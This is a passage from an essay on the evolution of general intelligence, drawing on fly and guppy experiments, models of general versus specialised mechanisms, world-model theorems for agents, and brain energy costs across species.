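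Other experiments support this. Flies have a durable form of long-term memory that requires making new proteins. Mery and Kawecki (2005) found in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* that flies that had to form this kind of memory coped less well with extreme stress, such as drying out, and died about 20% sooner. A less stable kind of memory, which needs no new protein, did not have this effect. Plaçais and Preat found in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events, although they can still form them if researchers artificially activate two pairs of neurons during training.

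The most convincing evidence is a trade-off between learning and lifespan in flies, which appears whichever of the two researchers select for. *Learning ability and longevity* reports that flies selected for better learning had shorter lives, and that flies selected for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* reports that flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae also became worse at learning, and suggests that such trade-offs may be why fruit flies still have the potential to evolve better learning.

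Despite these costs, better learning can evolve even where the best choice stays the same. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, rewarded the same choice in every generation. Some fly populations always did best by laying eggs on orange and others on pineapple. In half of the set-ups, the flies could also use quinine to learn which fruit to avoid. Flies in these set-ups evolved better learning, even though an inherited preference would have served them just as well.

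The hen example suggests an explanation. An inherited preference beats learning only once it is nearly always right, and these flies began with a weak one. In Mery's other tests, untrained flies laid about 58% of their eggs on orange. While a preference is that weak, a fly that learns has an advantage even if the world never changes. So p depends on both how stable the environment is and how far selection has already shaped the inherited behaviour. A species that has just moved into a perfectly stable habitat could still gain from learning for many generations.

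Learning can also change how fast the inherited preference evolves. Among the flies that always did best on pineapple, those that could learn evolved a stronger inherited preference for it than those that could not. According to Mery, learning can speed up selection by widening the differences in breeding success between flies with strong and weak inherited preferences, or slow it down by narrowing them.

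### How selection can favour coping with the new

The animals discussed so far faced familiar choices whose best answers had changed. General intelligence also includes the ability to solve problems that an animal's ancestors never met, and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 2002 that this ability presents a paradox. Natural selection builds a complex trait by favouring it over many generations, so the conditions that make the trait useful have to recur. A truly new problem has never occurred before, so it is hard to see how selection could have produced a mechanism for solving it.

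Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* that an animal's goals recur even when the ways of reaching them do not. Hunger evolved long ago, and a child can use it to judge whether an attempt to get food has worked. The child might call a parent, copy someone who is eating, find food by luck or make a plan. Selection can favour any mechanism that succeeds in getting food, even if the particular solution is new. Motives also help with the problem of relevance, since a hungry animal doesn't have to consider every possible action.

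Chiappe and MacDonald use ravens as an example. When the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, some ravens worked out how to pull up a length with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again. The sequence was new, although each movement may be inherited. Chiappe and MacDonald conclude that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty and unpredictability, and they drop the requirement that an adaptation respond to recurring features of the environment. They require only that a trait helped its owners to breed "with sufficient frequency over evolutionary time".

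Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that this implicitly assumes recurrence, because nothing can happen with sufficient frequency unless it happens repeatedly. In his view, no problem is completely new, because each one combines details that may never occur again with abstract relations that have always been there. He names three such relations: some things cause others, some events reliably go together, and things that are alike in one way tend to be alike in others. Over many generations the details average out, and selection can shape mechanisms that fit the relations.

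Koenigshofer discusses a problem that the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa had offered as an example of evolutionary novelty. Lightning sets fire to a tree near a camp, and the fire spreads towards the camp through dry brush. Kanazawa reasoned that the problem could not recur because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer objects that by this logic an apple falling in a different town would be a new kind of event. The place and time of the fire are new, but the relations that people at the camp rely on to deal with it are very old. They can recognise that it resembles earlier fires, predict what it will do to anything in its path, and use what they know about how water or dirt affects flames.

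Koenigshofer's answer to the paradox is the better one, and the fly experiments support it. The bad fruit changed from one generation to the next, but in every generation the fruit that tasted bitter early on was the wrong place to lay eggs later. Selection favoured flies that could use this relation. At generation 43, Mery tested the selected flies with apple and tomato, which had not been used in the selection. They learned to avoid whichever had been bitter, while the control flies did not. Stephens's condition for learning has the same form. The good food may differ in every generation, as long as early experience always predicts the rest of life.

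Part of Chiappe and MacDonald's answer also holds. An animal that understands cause and effect still needs something like hunger to tell good results from bad ones, or the understanding is no use to it. Their definition of an adaptation is also less contradictory than Koenigshofer claims. A mechanism can succeed often while solving a different problem each time, and selection acts on how well it does overall. But if it keeps succeeding, the problems must have something in common that it can use, and Koenigshofer explains what that is.

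Koenigshofer insists that the resulting mechanisms are specialised, each for one abstract relation, but this is mostly a matter of wording. A mechanism for detecting causes that works on fires, wounds and stone tools is general in the sense used here, because it serves many kinds of problem. A more serious limitation is that causes and similarities are present in every animal's environment, a clam's as much as an octopus's. His account therefore explains how selection could produce general intelligence, but not why it did so in only a few lineages.

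### Learning can be narrow too

An animal can cope with a changing environment through a very limited kind of learning, so changing environments don't explain why general intelligence evolved. For example, an inherited bias limits what animals learn from nausea, which they connect with a taste but not readily with a sound.

Dunlap and Stephens showed that selection can produce this sort of bias. In their second experiment, published in 2014, they paired a bad taste with a colour or an odour and varied how reliable each signal was. Dunlap-Lehtilä reports that after 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever signal had been reliable in their environment than about the other.

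Mery's flies became somewhat more versatile than this. Besides coping with apple and tomato, they did better than the controls when taught with a sugar reward instead of a bitter taste, according to Mery's unpublished data. Their learning had become broader, but they were still far from solving many kinds of problem. Dunlap's laboratory also used its evolved flies to study how far learning generalises. But Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from the laboratory, reports that the populations died out when the pandemic closed the laboratory, and that the researchers are still analysing the data.

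Like these experiments, the theory of changing environments is limited to one kind of choice at a time. A hen that could learn which of two foods was good, and nothing else, would still get 18.

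## Many different problems: when one general mechanism beats many special ones

An animal that faces many kinds of problem might do better with one general mechanism than with a module for each, even if none of the problems changes. But the general mechanism may handle each problem less well, just as a beak that can crack seeds, probe bark and tear meat is probably worse at each job than a beak shaped for that job alone. Whether the general mechanism is still better overall depends on how many problems the animal faces and how much they have in common.

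### A break-even model

Suppose the dune hen faces N kinds of problem, and a specialized module for each one uses m units of food a day. A general mechanism uses F units a day however many problems it serves, because parts such as working memory are useful for all of them. It uses another s units a day per problem to learn and store what is specific to that problem. The modules use Nm units in total and the general mechanism uses F + Ns, so the general mechanism uses less food when N is greater than F/(m − s).

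If F is 30, m is 5 and s is 2, the break-even point is 10 problems, where the modules and the general mechanism each require 50 units. With five problems, the modules require 25 and the general mechanism requires 40. With twenty, the modules require 100 and the general mechanism requires 70.

A varied life doesn't favour generality by itself. The jack-of-all-trades objection is that a general mechanism solves each problem a little worse than a module would, and any such shortfall adds to s. A shortfall of 1 unit raises s to 3 and the break-even point to 15 problems, and a shortfall of 2 raises the break-even point to 30. A shortfall of 3 makes s equal to m, and then modules are better no matter how many problems there are. The same thing happens if the problems share too little structure, because the hen then has to learn almost everything afresh for each one.

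An animal can also have both a general mechanism and special ones. If a slow response to hawks is fatal, a hen may need a module for hawks even if she also has a general mechanism. The general mechanism's benefits on her other problems must then outweigh the resources it uses.

In the model so far, every problem is worth solving. Suppose one is so rare that solving it brings in only 3 units a day on average. A module that uses 5 isn't worth having, so a specialised hen leaves the problem unsolved. A hen that already has the general mechanism uses 2 to solve it and gains 1. She would need more than 30 such problems to make up for F from these alone, but if her common problems already do that, each rare one adds to her net gain. A problem that none of her ancestors met is the extreme case, since she can't have inherited a module for it.

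Another argument for breadth works even if the problems have nothing in common. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that a species able to handle two easy situations is more likely to thrive than one that can handle only a harder third, if all three are equally common and equally rewarding. Suppose three kinds of problem each have four levels, which take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of resources to master, and the hen has 10 units. She can master all four levels of one kind, or two levels of all three, for a total of six with one unit left over. She should put everything into one kind only if its levels are worth more than three times as much as the others, because giving up the hardest level frees enough units for three easier levels of the other kinds. Real problems differ a lot in how common and how valuable they are, which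 weakens this argument in practice.

### What one task or many tasks make a mind represent

The number of tasks also affects what information an animal should keep about the world. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue in *Interface theory of perception* that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful actions rather than ones that resemble reality. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where the icons are useful partly because they hide the circuits.

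Suppose a frog's eggs hatch only in pools of medium saltiness. A frog that sees pools only as good or bad for eggs doesn't need to tell pools that are too fresh from pools that are too salty. In simulations by Hoffman's group, animals with this kind of perception drove animals with accurate perception to extinction. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that one such comparison was rigged, because the "accurate" animal's categories were placed so that it couldn't make distinctions near the best value. Shifting the categories slightly would probably have helped it a lot.

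In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) let evolution set the perceptual categories and still got Hoffman's result for a single task. But they point out that a frog has more than one task. If the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog has to tell fresh pools from salty ones, which it can't do if it sees pools only as "good for eggs" or "bad for eggs".

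In the simulation, each animal saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, and used the colours to choose between amounts. Its perception counted as accurate if the colours followed the order of the amounts, for example with 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green. Each run started with 1,000 animals with random colourings, and about 1% of the possible colourings were accurate. Animals that chose well had more offspring, which inherited their colourings with occasional mutations. Each run lasted 1,500 generations.

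With one task, accurate perception ended up as the most common type in only 8% of runs, mainly those where the best amounts happened to lie near one end. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Accurate perception also became the most common type more often when the tasks differed more. With only two tasks, it did so in about 10% of runs if the tasks were nearly identical, in 91% if their payoffs overlapped by about half, and in all runs if they overlapped by about a tenth.

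The winners were generalists. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the animals split the amounts as evenly as they could, with five in one colour and six in the other. A frog that divided pools this way would be bad at finding the medium ones, so a specialist in egg-laying would beat it at that task. The generalist won because it did reasonably well across the whole set of tasks.

Calling an animal "accurate" overstates its ability if it can only tell small from large. A more serious limitation is that each animal had to use the same colours for every task. Berke and colleagues defend this by pointing to visual illusions, which persist even when people know they are illusions, but they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can change perception. If a frog could see pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, it would in effect have two modules, and the simulation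 included no such animal. The results therefore show what a shared mechanism should be like if an animal has one, but not whether sharing is better than having separate mechanisms, which is the question the break-even model addresses.

### Which distinctions a set of tasks preserves

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva gives a general rule for a representation shared between tasks. The best one keeps two states of the world apart if any task the animal actually meets treats them differently, and it can merge states that none of the tasks distinguishes. The frog needs to tell medium pools from the rest to lay eggs, and fresh pools from the rest to feed, so it needs three categories: fresh, medium and salty. If muddiness affects neither task, the frog can ignore it.

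A frog with these three categories has all the information a specialist in either task would have. The compromise in the simulation came from having only two colours. So a generalist can do each task as well as a specialist if it has enough capacity to keep every distinction its tasks require.

An animal with more information can still do worse at a task if it doesn't keep the distinctions the task requires. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) use a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent that has to name the first digit needs only one bit of information to do so perfectly, by grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. Another agent merges 00 with 10 but keeps the other two states separate. It has 1.5 bits on average, but it can name the first digit only 75% of the time, because it can't tell 00 from 10.

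The same world shows how varied tasks can prepare an animal for a new one. If the agent sometimes has to name the first digit and sometimes the second, it has to keep all four states apart, which takes 2 bits. That is also enough information to tell whether the two digits match, a task it has never faced. It would still have to learn the right response to each state, but not a new way of perceiving the world. An agent that had only named the first digit could do no better than chance at the matching task.

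*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the rule to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Such a model has to distinguish two states of the world only if some of its training text continues differently depending on which one holds.

Dalla Riva tested this on very small models trained on programs in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets. He varied how much of the training code kept its brackets, and included no labels for whether they were balanced. He then measured how much better each model predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Unsurprisingly, a model trained entirely on code without brackets showed no difference (−0.002). The difference was 0.46 at the 10% setting and 0.78 at 100%. The jump at 10% suggests that a distinction can survive even if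 only a small share of the tasks depend on it.

Another experiment fits the theory but is less informative, because almost any other theory would predict the same result. Models trained on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered.

### Why competence at many goals requires a world model

To solve problems, an animal has to know what its actions will do, as well as tell states apart. A world model is internal information sufficient to predict an action's effects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have one, whatever it is made of and however it learned.

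Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and n is called the depth. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Someone who knew only how the agent acts when given various goals could then estimate every P with an error of at most

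√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, the depth is 51 and the failure rate is 0, the maximum error is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so we can infer from the agent's behaviour that the true probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A depth of 201 halves the maximum error to 0.05. For a less competent agent with a failure rate of 50%, the maximum error at depth 51 rises only to 0.14.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a peck opens a seed case 70% of the time, and a hen can aim either to open at most k cases with her next 50 pecks or to open more than k. She should choose "more than k" if k is 10 and "at most k" if k is 45. A hen that chooses perfectly switches when k reaches 35, so an observer can divide 35 by 50 and recover the 70%. She couldn't have chosen so well without information about how often a peck works, though she need not have worked out any percentages.

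Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, twice P. So a competent agent can know almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, they recovered a fairly accurate model from its behaviour, and the average error fell as the agent became able to handle deeper goals.

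They also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Even if the agent is perfect at these goals, its behaviour puts no useful limits on the probabilities. Roughly speaking, it only has to know which action is better. A hen that prefers beetles to snails behaves the same way whether those choices succeed 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%. The theorem also doesn't cover a long routine with a single purpose, such as the poison frog's delivery of its tadpoles, because it requires competence at many different goals.

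*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. This brings it closer to real animals, which can't see what is under the bark before they lift it. An agent that acts partly at random must still know its world, although an observer recovers a less accurate model from its choices. The result for random behaviour requires the agent's failure rate to be below 50%.

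Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could make it unnecessary to invoke uncertain resources or a complex social life to explain how human-like abilities evolved. The proof uses simple navigation tasks for a solitary agent. If a mistake could be fatal, an animal would have to get such tasks right without practice, so it would need a world model, which could also support planning and imagination.

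This goes too far. The theorem shows what an animal must have if it is competent at many multi-step goals but, like Koenigshofer's account, it doesn't explain why only a few lineages became that competent. Uncertain resources and social life are candidate explanations for that difference. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true once an animal dies, so the appeal to fatal mistakes fits badly with it.

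### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average, if every possible problem counts equally. This no-free-lunch theorem for search seems to show that no mechanism can be good at everything. A similar theorem applies to learning and prediction.

Suppose a hen turns over a row of 20 stones one by one, trying to predict whether each hides a beetle. There are 2^20 possible arrangements of beetles, or about a million. If they are all equally likely, then whatever she has found so far, half of the arrangements still possible have a beetle under the next stone. She will be right half the time on average, whether she predicts the same as last time, predicts the opposite or guesses at random.

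Real beetles prefer damp ground, so neighbouring stones tend to be alike. If neighbours match 80% of the time, a hen that expects each stone to be like the last one will be right 80% of the time. The theorem still holds, because her rule does equally badly in worlds where neighbours usually differ, though she doesn't live in such a world. In less than 1% of the million arrangements, at least 15 of the 19 neighbouring pairs match. The theorem's average counts every arrangement equally, although the hen will rarely meet anything like the other 99%.

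So the theorem rules out a mechanism that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at a wide range of problems in a world with regularities. Koenigshofer's abstract relations, such as causes having reliable effects, are such regularities. A general mechanism has to rely on some of them and would fail in a world without them.

The theorem does not favour specialists either, because a module for finding beetles also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible arrangements. If every arrangement were equally likely, the best hen would be the one whose brain used the least energy.

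The frog simulations also depend on a regularity, since Berke and colleagues assume that similar amounts of a resource have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, they would expect no type of perception to do better than the others. In the break-even model, this corresponds to problems that share no structure, where s is at least as large as m.

### Costs, learning speed and search

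The theorems about representations and world models describe what a successful agent must know, but not what resources that knowledge requires, how long it takes to acquire, or whether evolution or training would find a design that can acquire it.

A penalty on information can reverse the result by itself. In the four-state world, an agent that has to name both digits, one at a time, needs 2 bits to be right every time. A cruder agent that lumps three of the states together has only 0.81 bits but is still right 75% of the time. If a perfect score is worth 1 and each bit lowers the score by more than about 0.21, the cruder agent scores higher. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues likewise find that the size of the penalty on a resource can determine which of two representations does better. Dalla Riva shows that when keeping distinctions carries a penalty, an agent should first drop those that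 help least relative to their penalty. An animal might therefore lose the distinctions that would have been useful for a rare or new problem.

The world-model theorem begins with an agent that is already competent, so it doesn't address how quickly an animal can learn, which is at least as serious a gap. A world with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action. Estimating a 50% chance with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 tries, so an animal that tested each combination separately this precisely would need 2,500 tries. Most animals would die first, and a real environment has far more than 20 states. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, but learning is most useful when circumstances change. An animal can learn faster if it treats similar situations alike or inherits some expectations, but the theorem doesn't explain how it would come to do either.

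Finally, a search may fail to find a good solution even when one exists. Accurate perception evolved in the simulations by Berke and colleagues, but those animals had only eleven colours to get right. Dalla Riva says explicitly that the theorems about language models concern the best possible solution, not what ordinary training will reach.

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where training missed the general solution. Pairs of artificial agents learned to make soup in a cooking game, where each agent could make whole soups or do only one part of the job. As the number of possible situations grew, the agents tended to specialise even where two generalists would have been more efficient. The division of labour was between agents, so it is only a loose parallel to modules within one mind.

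The break-even model has the same problem. Suppose a hen already has ten modules, which require 50 units in total, when an eleventh problem appears. Another module would bring the total to 55. A general mechanism for all eleven problems would require only 52, so it is the better design. But if the mechanism first appears in a hen that still has her ten modules and uses it only for the new problem, her total is 82. Selection will favour the extra module unless something else has already covered most of F.

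## The cost of a large brain and the species that can afford it

In the break-even model, a general mechanism uses a fixed amount of food, F, before it brings any benefit. In a real animal, much of F feeds brain tissue. If nearly every species would gain from being a little cleverer, as Burkart and colleagues argue, then the food this tissue needs must partly determine which species evolved more of it, and some species can't get enough food to support more.

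### Energy in adults and in the young

Most mammals spend 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Monkeys and apes spend about 8%. Adult humans spend 20–25%, although the brain is only 2% of the body's mass. Human newborns spend roughly 87%, and five-year-olds 44%.

A hungry animal can save energy by growing more slowly or by not breeding, but it can't reduce the energy supply to its brain. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) report that interruptions to this supply generally cause lasting harm to brain development. A larger brain therefore means an animal needs more food when food is scarce, as well as on average.

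A large brain is hardest to sustain in young animals, because it uses energy long before it has grown and learned enough to help find food. Young mammals also have larger brains for their size than adults do, because the brain finishes growing before the body, and brain tissue uses more energy per gram while its connections are still forming. Young animals are poor foragers, and adults may push them out of the best feeding places. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem: to feed its large growing brain, a young animal would need skills that it can't have until that brain has developed.

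### Why a slow life suits only some species

Species with larger brains for their body size mature later. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) reports that if a primate species' relative brain size is one standard deviation larger, its females first breed 0.6 standard deviations later and have 0.5 standard deviations fewer births per year. Its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer, which probably doesn't make up for the lost births. Populations of the largest-brained primates can barely grow even under ideal conditions, so these species can't withstand many extra deaths.

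Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler argue that a larger brain delays breeding, which keeps some species from evolving one. An animal that breeds later is more likely to die before it has bred. The delay does little harm in a species whose adults mostly survive from year to year, and a longer life can make up for it. But if many adults die each year whatever they do, the delay means that most animals die before breeding.

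Suppose a larger brain delays the dune hen's first breeding by two years but cuts her risk of dying in any year by a fifth. In a safe habitat, where 10% of hens die each year, a hen that reaches breeding age breeds for 10 seasons on average (1/0.10). With the larger brain, 8% die each year and the average rises to 12.5 seasons. But a larger-brained hen has only an 85% chance (0.92²) of surviving the two extra years before she breeds, so her expected total is 10.6 seasons, slightly more than the 10 she would have with a smaller brain.

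In a dangerous habitat, where 40% of hens die each year, the larger brain lowers annual deaths to 32%. This raises the average breeding life from 2.5 seasons to 3.1, but only 46% of the hens survive the two extra years, so the expected number of breeding seasons falls to 1.4. Selection therefore favours the larger brain only in the safe habitat, even though it cuts deaths by the same fraction in both.

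The result depends on how many deaths a larger brain can prevent. If it cut the yearly risk in the dangerous habitat from 40% to 15%, the expected number of seasons would rise to 4.8. So among species with many predators, the filter excludes only those whose predators kill clever and stupid animals alike.

### Help with raising the young

By feeding and guarding their young, parents can make a large brain advantageous even in the dangerous habitat. If they protected large-brained young so well that only 5% died in each of the two extra years, a large-brained hen would have 2.8 breeding seasons on average instead of 1.4, compared with 2.5 for a small-brained hen.

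Birds fit this account, since species with helpless chicks have larger brains as adults, relative to body size. Ducklings hatch with well-developed brains and find their own food, whereas young crows hatch helpless and depend on their parents until their brains have finished growing. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 species and found that brain size was correlated with how the chicks develop and how the species forages.

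The same contrast was evidence against an earlier version of the idea, Robert Martin's proposal that the energy a mother passes to her embryo limits the size of its brain. If that were right, the chicks with the most developed brains at hatching would become the adults with the largest brains, but they don't. Van Schaik and colleagues resolve this by also counting the food that parents bring after hatching and the contributions of fathers and other helpers.

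In primates, better survival of the young may be the largest benefit of a big brain. Song and van Schaik compared wild females of 18 species and found that a larger share survived to breeding age in species with larger brains, even though they took longer to reach it. Survival was 0.77 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of relative brain size, compared with 0.47 for body size. The survival advantage already appeared in the first year of life, when infants can do little to protect themselves, so much of it probably comes from the parents' skill.

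Eighteen species is a small sample, and the result may have another explanation. A mother whose young depend on her for years does best by avoiding risks and breeding slowly, which would help both her and her young survive even if a larger brain did not.

Shared care may also explain why the link between brain size and long life is weaker in birds than in mammals. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports that relative brain size explains about 4% of the variation in lifespan among birds and 13% among mammals, while an older study of primates found more than 40%. In about 90% of bird species, both parents or a larger group raise the young. These species have more food to put into growing brains, so they may have less need to develop slowly and live long.

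Most primate mothers get little help raising their young. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* cites an estimate by Isler and van Schaik that an ape mother on her own could not feed offspring whose brains will grow to more than about 700 grams. They call this limit the "gray ceiling". Modern human brains are roughly twice that weight.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't show what a larger brain does by itself, because large-brained species also differ from others in many other ways. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues therefore bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. A guppy's brain can only be weighed after the fish dies, so the team let each pair breed before measuring the parents' brains. They started with 75 pairs in each of three populations, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or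 smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes the first results. The team put a card with two symbols at one end of a fish's tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food by the same number. They then showed the fish the cards without food and watched which way it swam. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

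Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had measured learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues answer the first point well, since the fish got no other food and so must all have eaten during training. Their answer to the second is weaker. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference (p = 0.19), but that doesn't rule out a small one.

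Later tests on guppies gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a reversal-learning test of 96 females, in which the rewarded choice switched back and forth and brain size made no difference to the strategies they used. This null result matters more than most because reversal learning was the task most closely related to G in Deaner's comparison of primates. The guppy studies show that a larger brain can improve some kinds of learning, but not yet that it makes a fish more generally intelligent.

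In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) also tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large-brained and small-brained fish of each sex. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38% and 40%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may see them more easily, which could cancel out any advantage in escaping.

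Without predators, the large-brained fish died sooner. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies alone in tanks with plenty of food. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, and small-brained fish lived 1,274. Earlier experiments had found that the large-brained lines also grew more slowly when young and had weaker innate immunity, the body's first defence against infection. The large-brained fish did not eat more or digest their food better, so the larger brain probably used energy that would otherwise have gone to the rest of the body.

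So the same increase in brain size lengthened females' lives where a predator was the main danger and shortened them where it was not. The stream experiment is good evidence that some deaths from predators can be avoided. But it tested only one predator species, and *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider evidence on predation and brain evolution as inconclusive.

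The anthropologist Leslie Aiello had proposed with Peter Wheeler that a smaller gut frees energy for a larger brain. She told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of "extending the conclusion beyond guppies". Other species may save the energy elsewhere, and she wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

### What brain size measures

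Most of this research uses brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Because larger animals have larger brains, researchers usually correct for body size by calculating how far each species' brain size is above or below what they would expect for its body. It is unclear whether this correction helps. In MacLean's test of 36 species, absolute brain size predicted self-control, while relative brain size was only weakly linked to it.

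Brain size also depends on things that have little to do with reasoning. Van Schaik and colleagues note that it rises with the amount of sensory information a species handles, as in fish that sense electric fields, with the precision of its movements, and, in lizards, with the number of legs. They still think size is some indication of general ability, partly because it correlates with intelligence within species, where senses and limbs hardly vary. In humans that correlation is modest but reliable, and researchers have since found it in chimpanzees and in one species of thrush.

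Neuron counts are a more direct measure than brain size of how much processing a brain can do. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that female guppies from the large-brained lines had brains about 15% larger, with about 12% more neurons. In distantly related groups, brains of the same size can have very different neuron counts. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Burkart and colleagues use such differences to explain how a crow can rival an ape even though the crow's brain is far smaller.

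A brain with densely packed neurons still needs energy for each one. Van Schaik and colleagues say the argument from energy demands holds even after researchers allow for differences in neuron density between groups. Those differences do, however, make it a mistake to rank a crow against a monkey by brain weight.

The location of the neurons also matters. Researchers have bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, rather than a larger brain overall. Males with larger telencephalons did better on a test of self-control, according to *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that a difference of about 10% in telencephalon volume affected whole groups.

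### The octopus

The octopus is the hardest case for the life-history argument, and Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen raised it in a reply to Burkart and colleagues. Most octopuses live alone, die young and have many predators. A female produces thousands of young, most of which die, and nobody feeds or teaches them. Yet octopuses explore, play and use tools. Holekamp and Miikkulainen took this as evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a slow, safe life or the chance to learn from others. Burkart and colleagues think learning from others lets a species get more skill out of the same brain tissue.

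Burkart and colleagues accept that the octopus is an exception, but reply that their account describes what makes intelligence easier to evolve when other things are equal. Exploring may be unusually rewarding or safe for an octopus. They also suggest that octopuses may have impressive specialised abilities instead of general intelligence. Opening a jar, for instance, is similar to opening a clam. Only a broad battery of tests could show whether they are right, and nobody has yet given octopuses one.

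Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested a different explanation on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. They started from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but holds more useful knowledge. The model was built for social animals, but it also produced large brains in animals that learn alone, if what they learn brings in enough calories. Because learning alone is slow and inefficient, such animals should have a short juvenile period and start using what they know early. This pattern fits a short-lived animal much better than the life-history filter does.

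The model predicts larger brains in rich, complex habitats and no benefit from living in groups. Species that live on or near the seafloor did have larger brains for their body size than species of open water, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species from shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Group-living species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval included zero (−0.60 to 0.17).

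The habitat result is more informative than the group-life result, because the model is compatible with a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and group life. But Basava and colleagues point out that larger brains may have let some species move into more complex habitats, rather than complex habitats leading to larger brains. Their measure of brain size also leaves out the arms, which contain about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons.

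Octopuses may also avoid part of the bootstrapping problem. Cephalopod brains keep maturing through the juvenile period and possibly into adulthood, so a hatchling doesn't have to support a nearly full-sized brain while it is still an unskilled hunter.

*Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* argues that competition with fish, which are also their main predators, shaped how cephalopods evolved. An animal with a soft body and no outer shell depends heavily on camouflage, hiding places and quick changes of tactics, so a better brain may prevent many of the deaths that would otherwise keep a larger one from evolving. Basava and colleagues tried to include the number of predators each species faces, but the records were too incomplete to test this idea.

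## Food, seasons and new habitats

A large brain uses extra food every day, so biologists have long suspected that it evolved because it helps animals find food. Fruit, for example, ripens on different trees at different times, and an ape that remembers which trees should have ripe fruit can go straight to them. Other food is nourishing but hidden in shells, wood or soil. In 1977 Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed that getting at such hidden food, called extractive foraging, explains the tool use and intelligence of capuchin monkeys and great apes.

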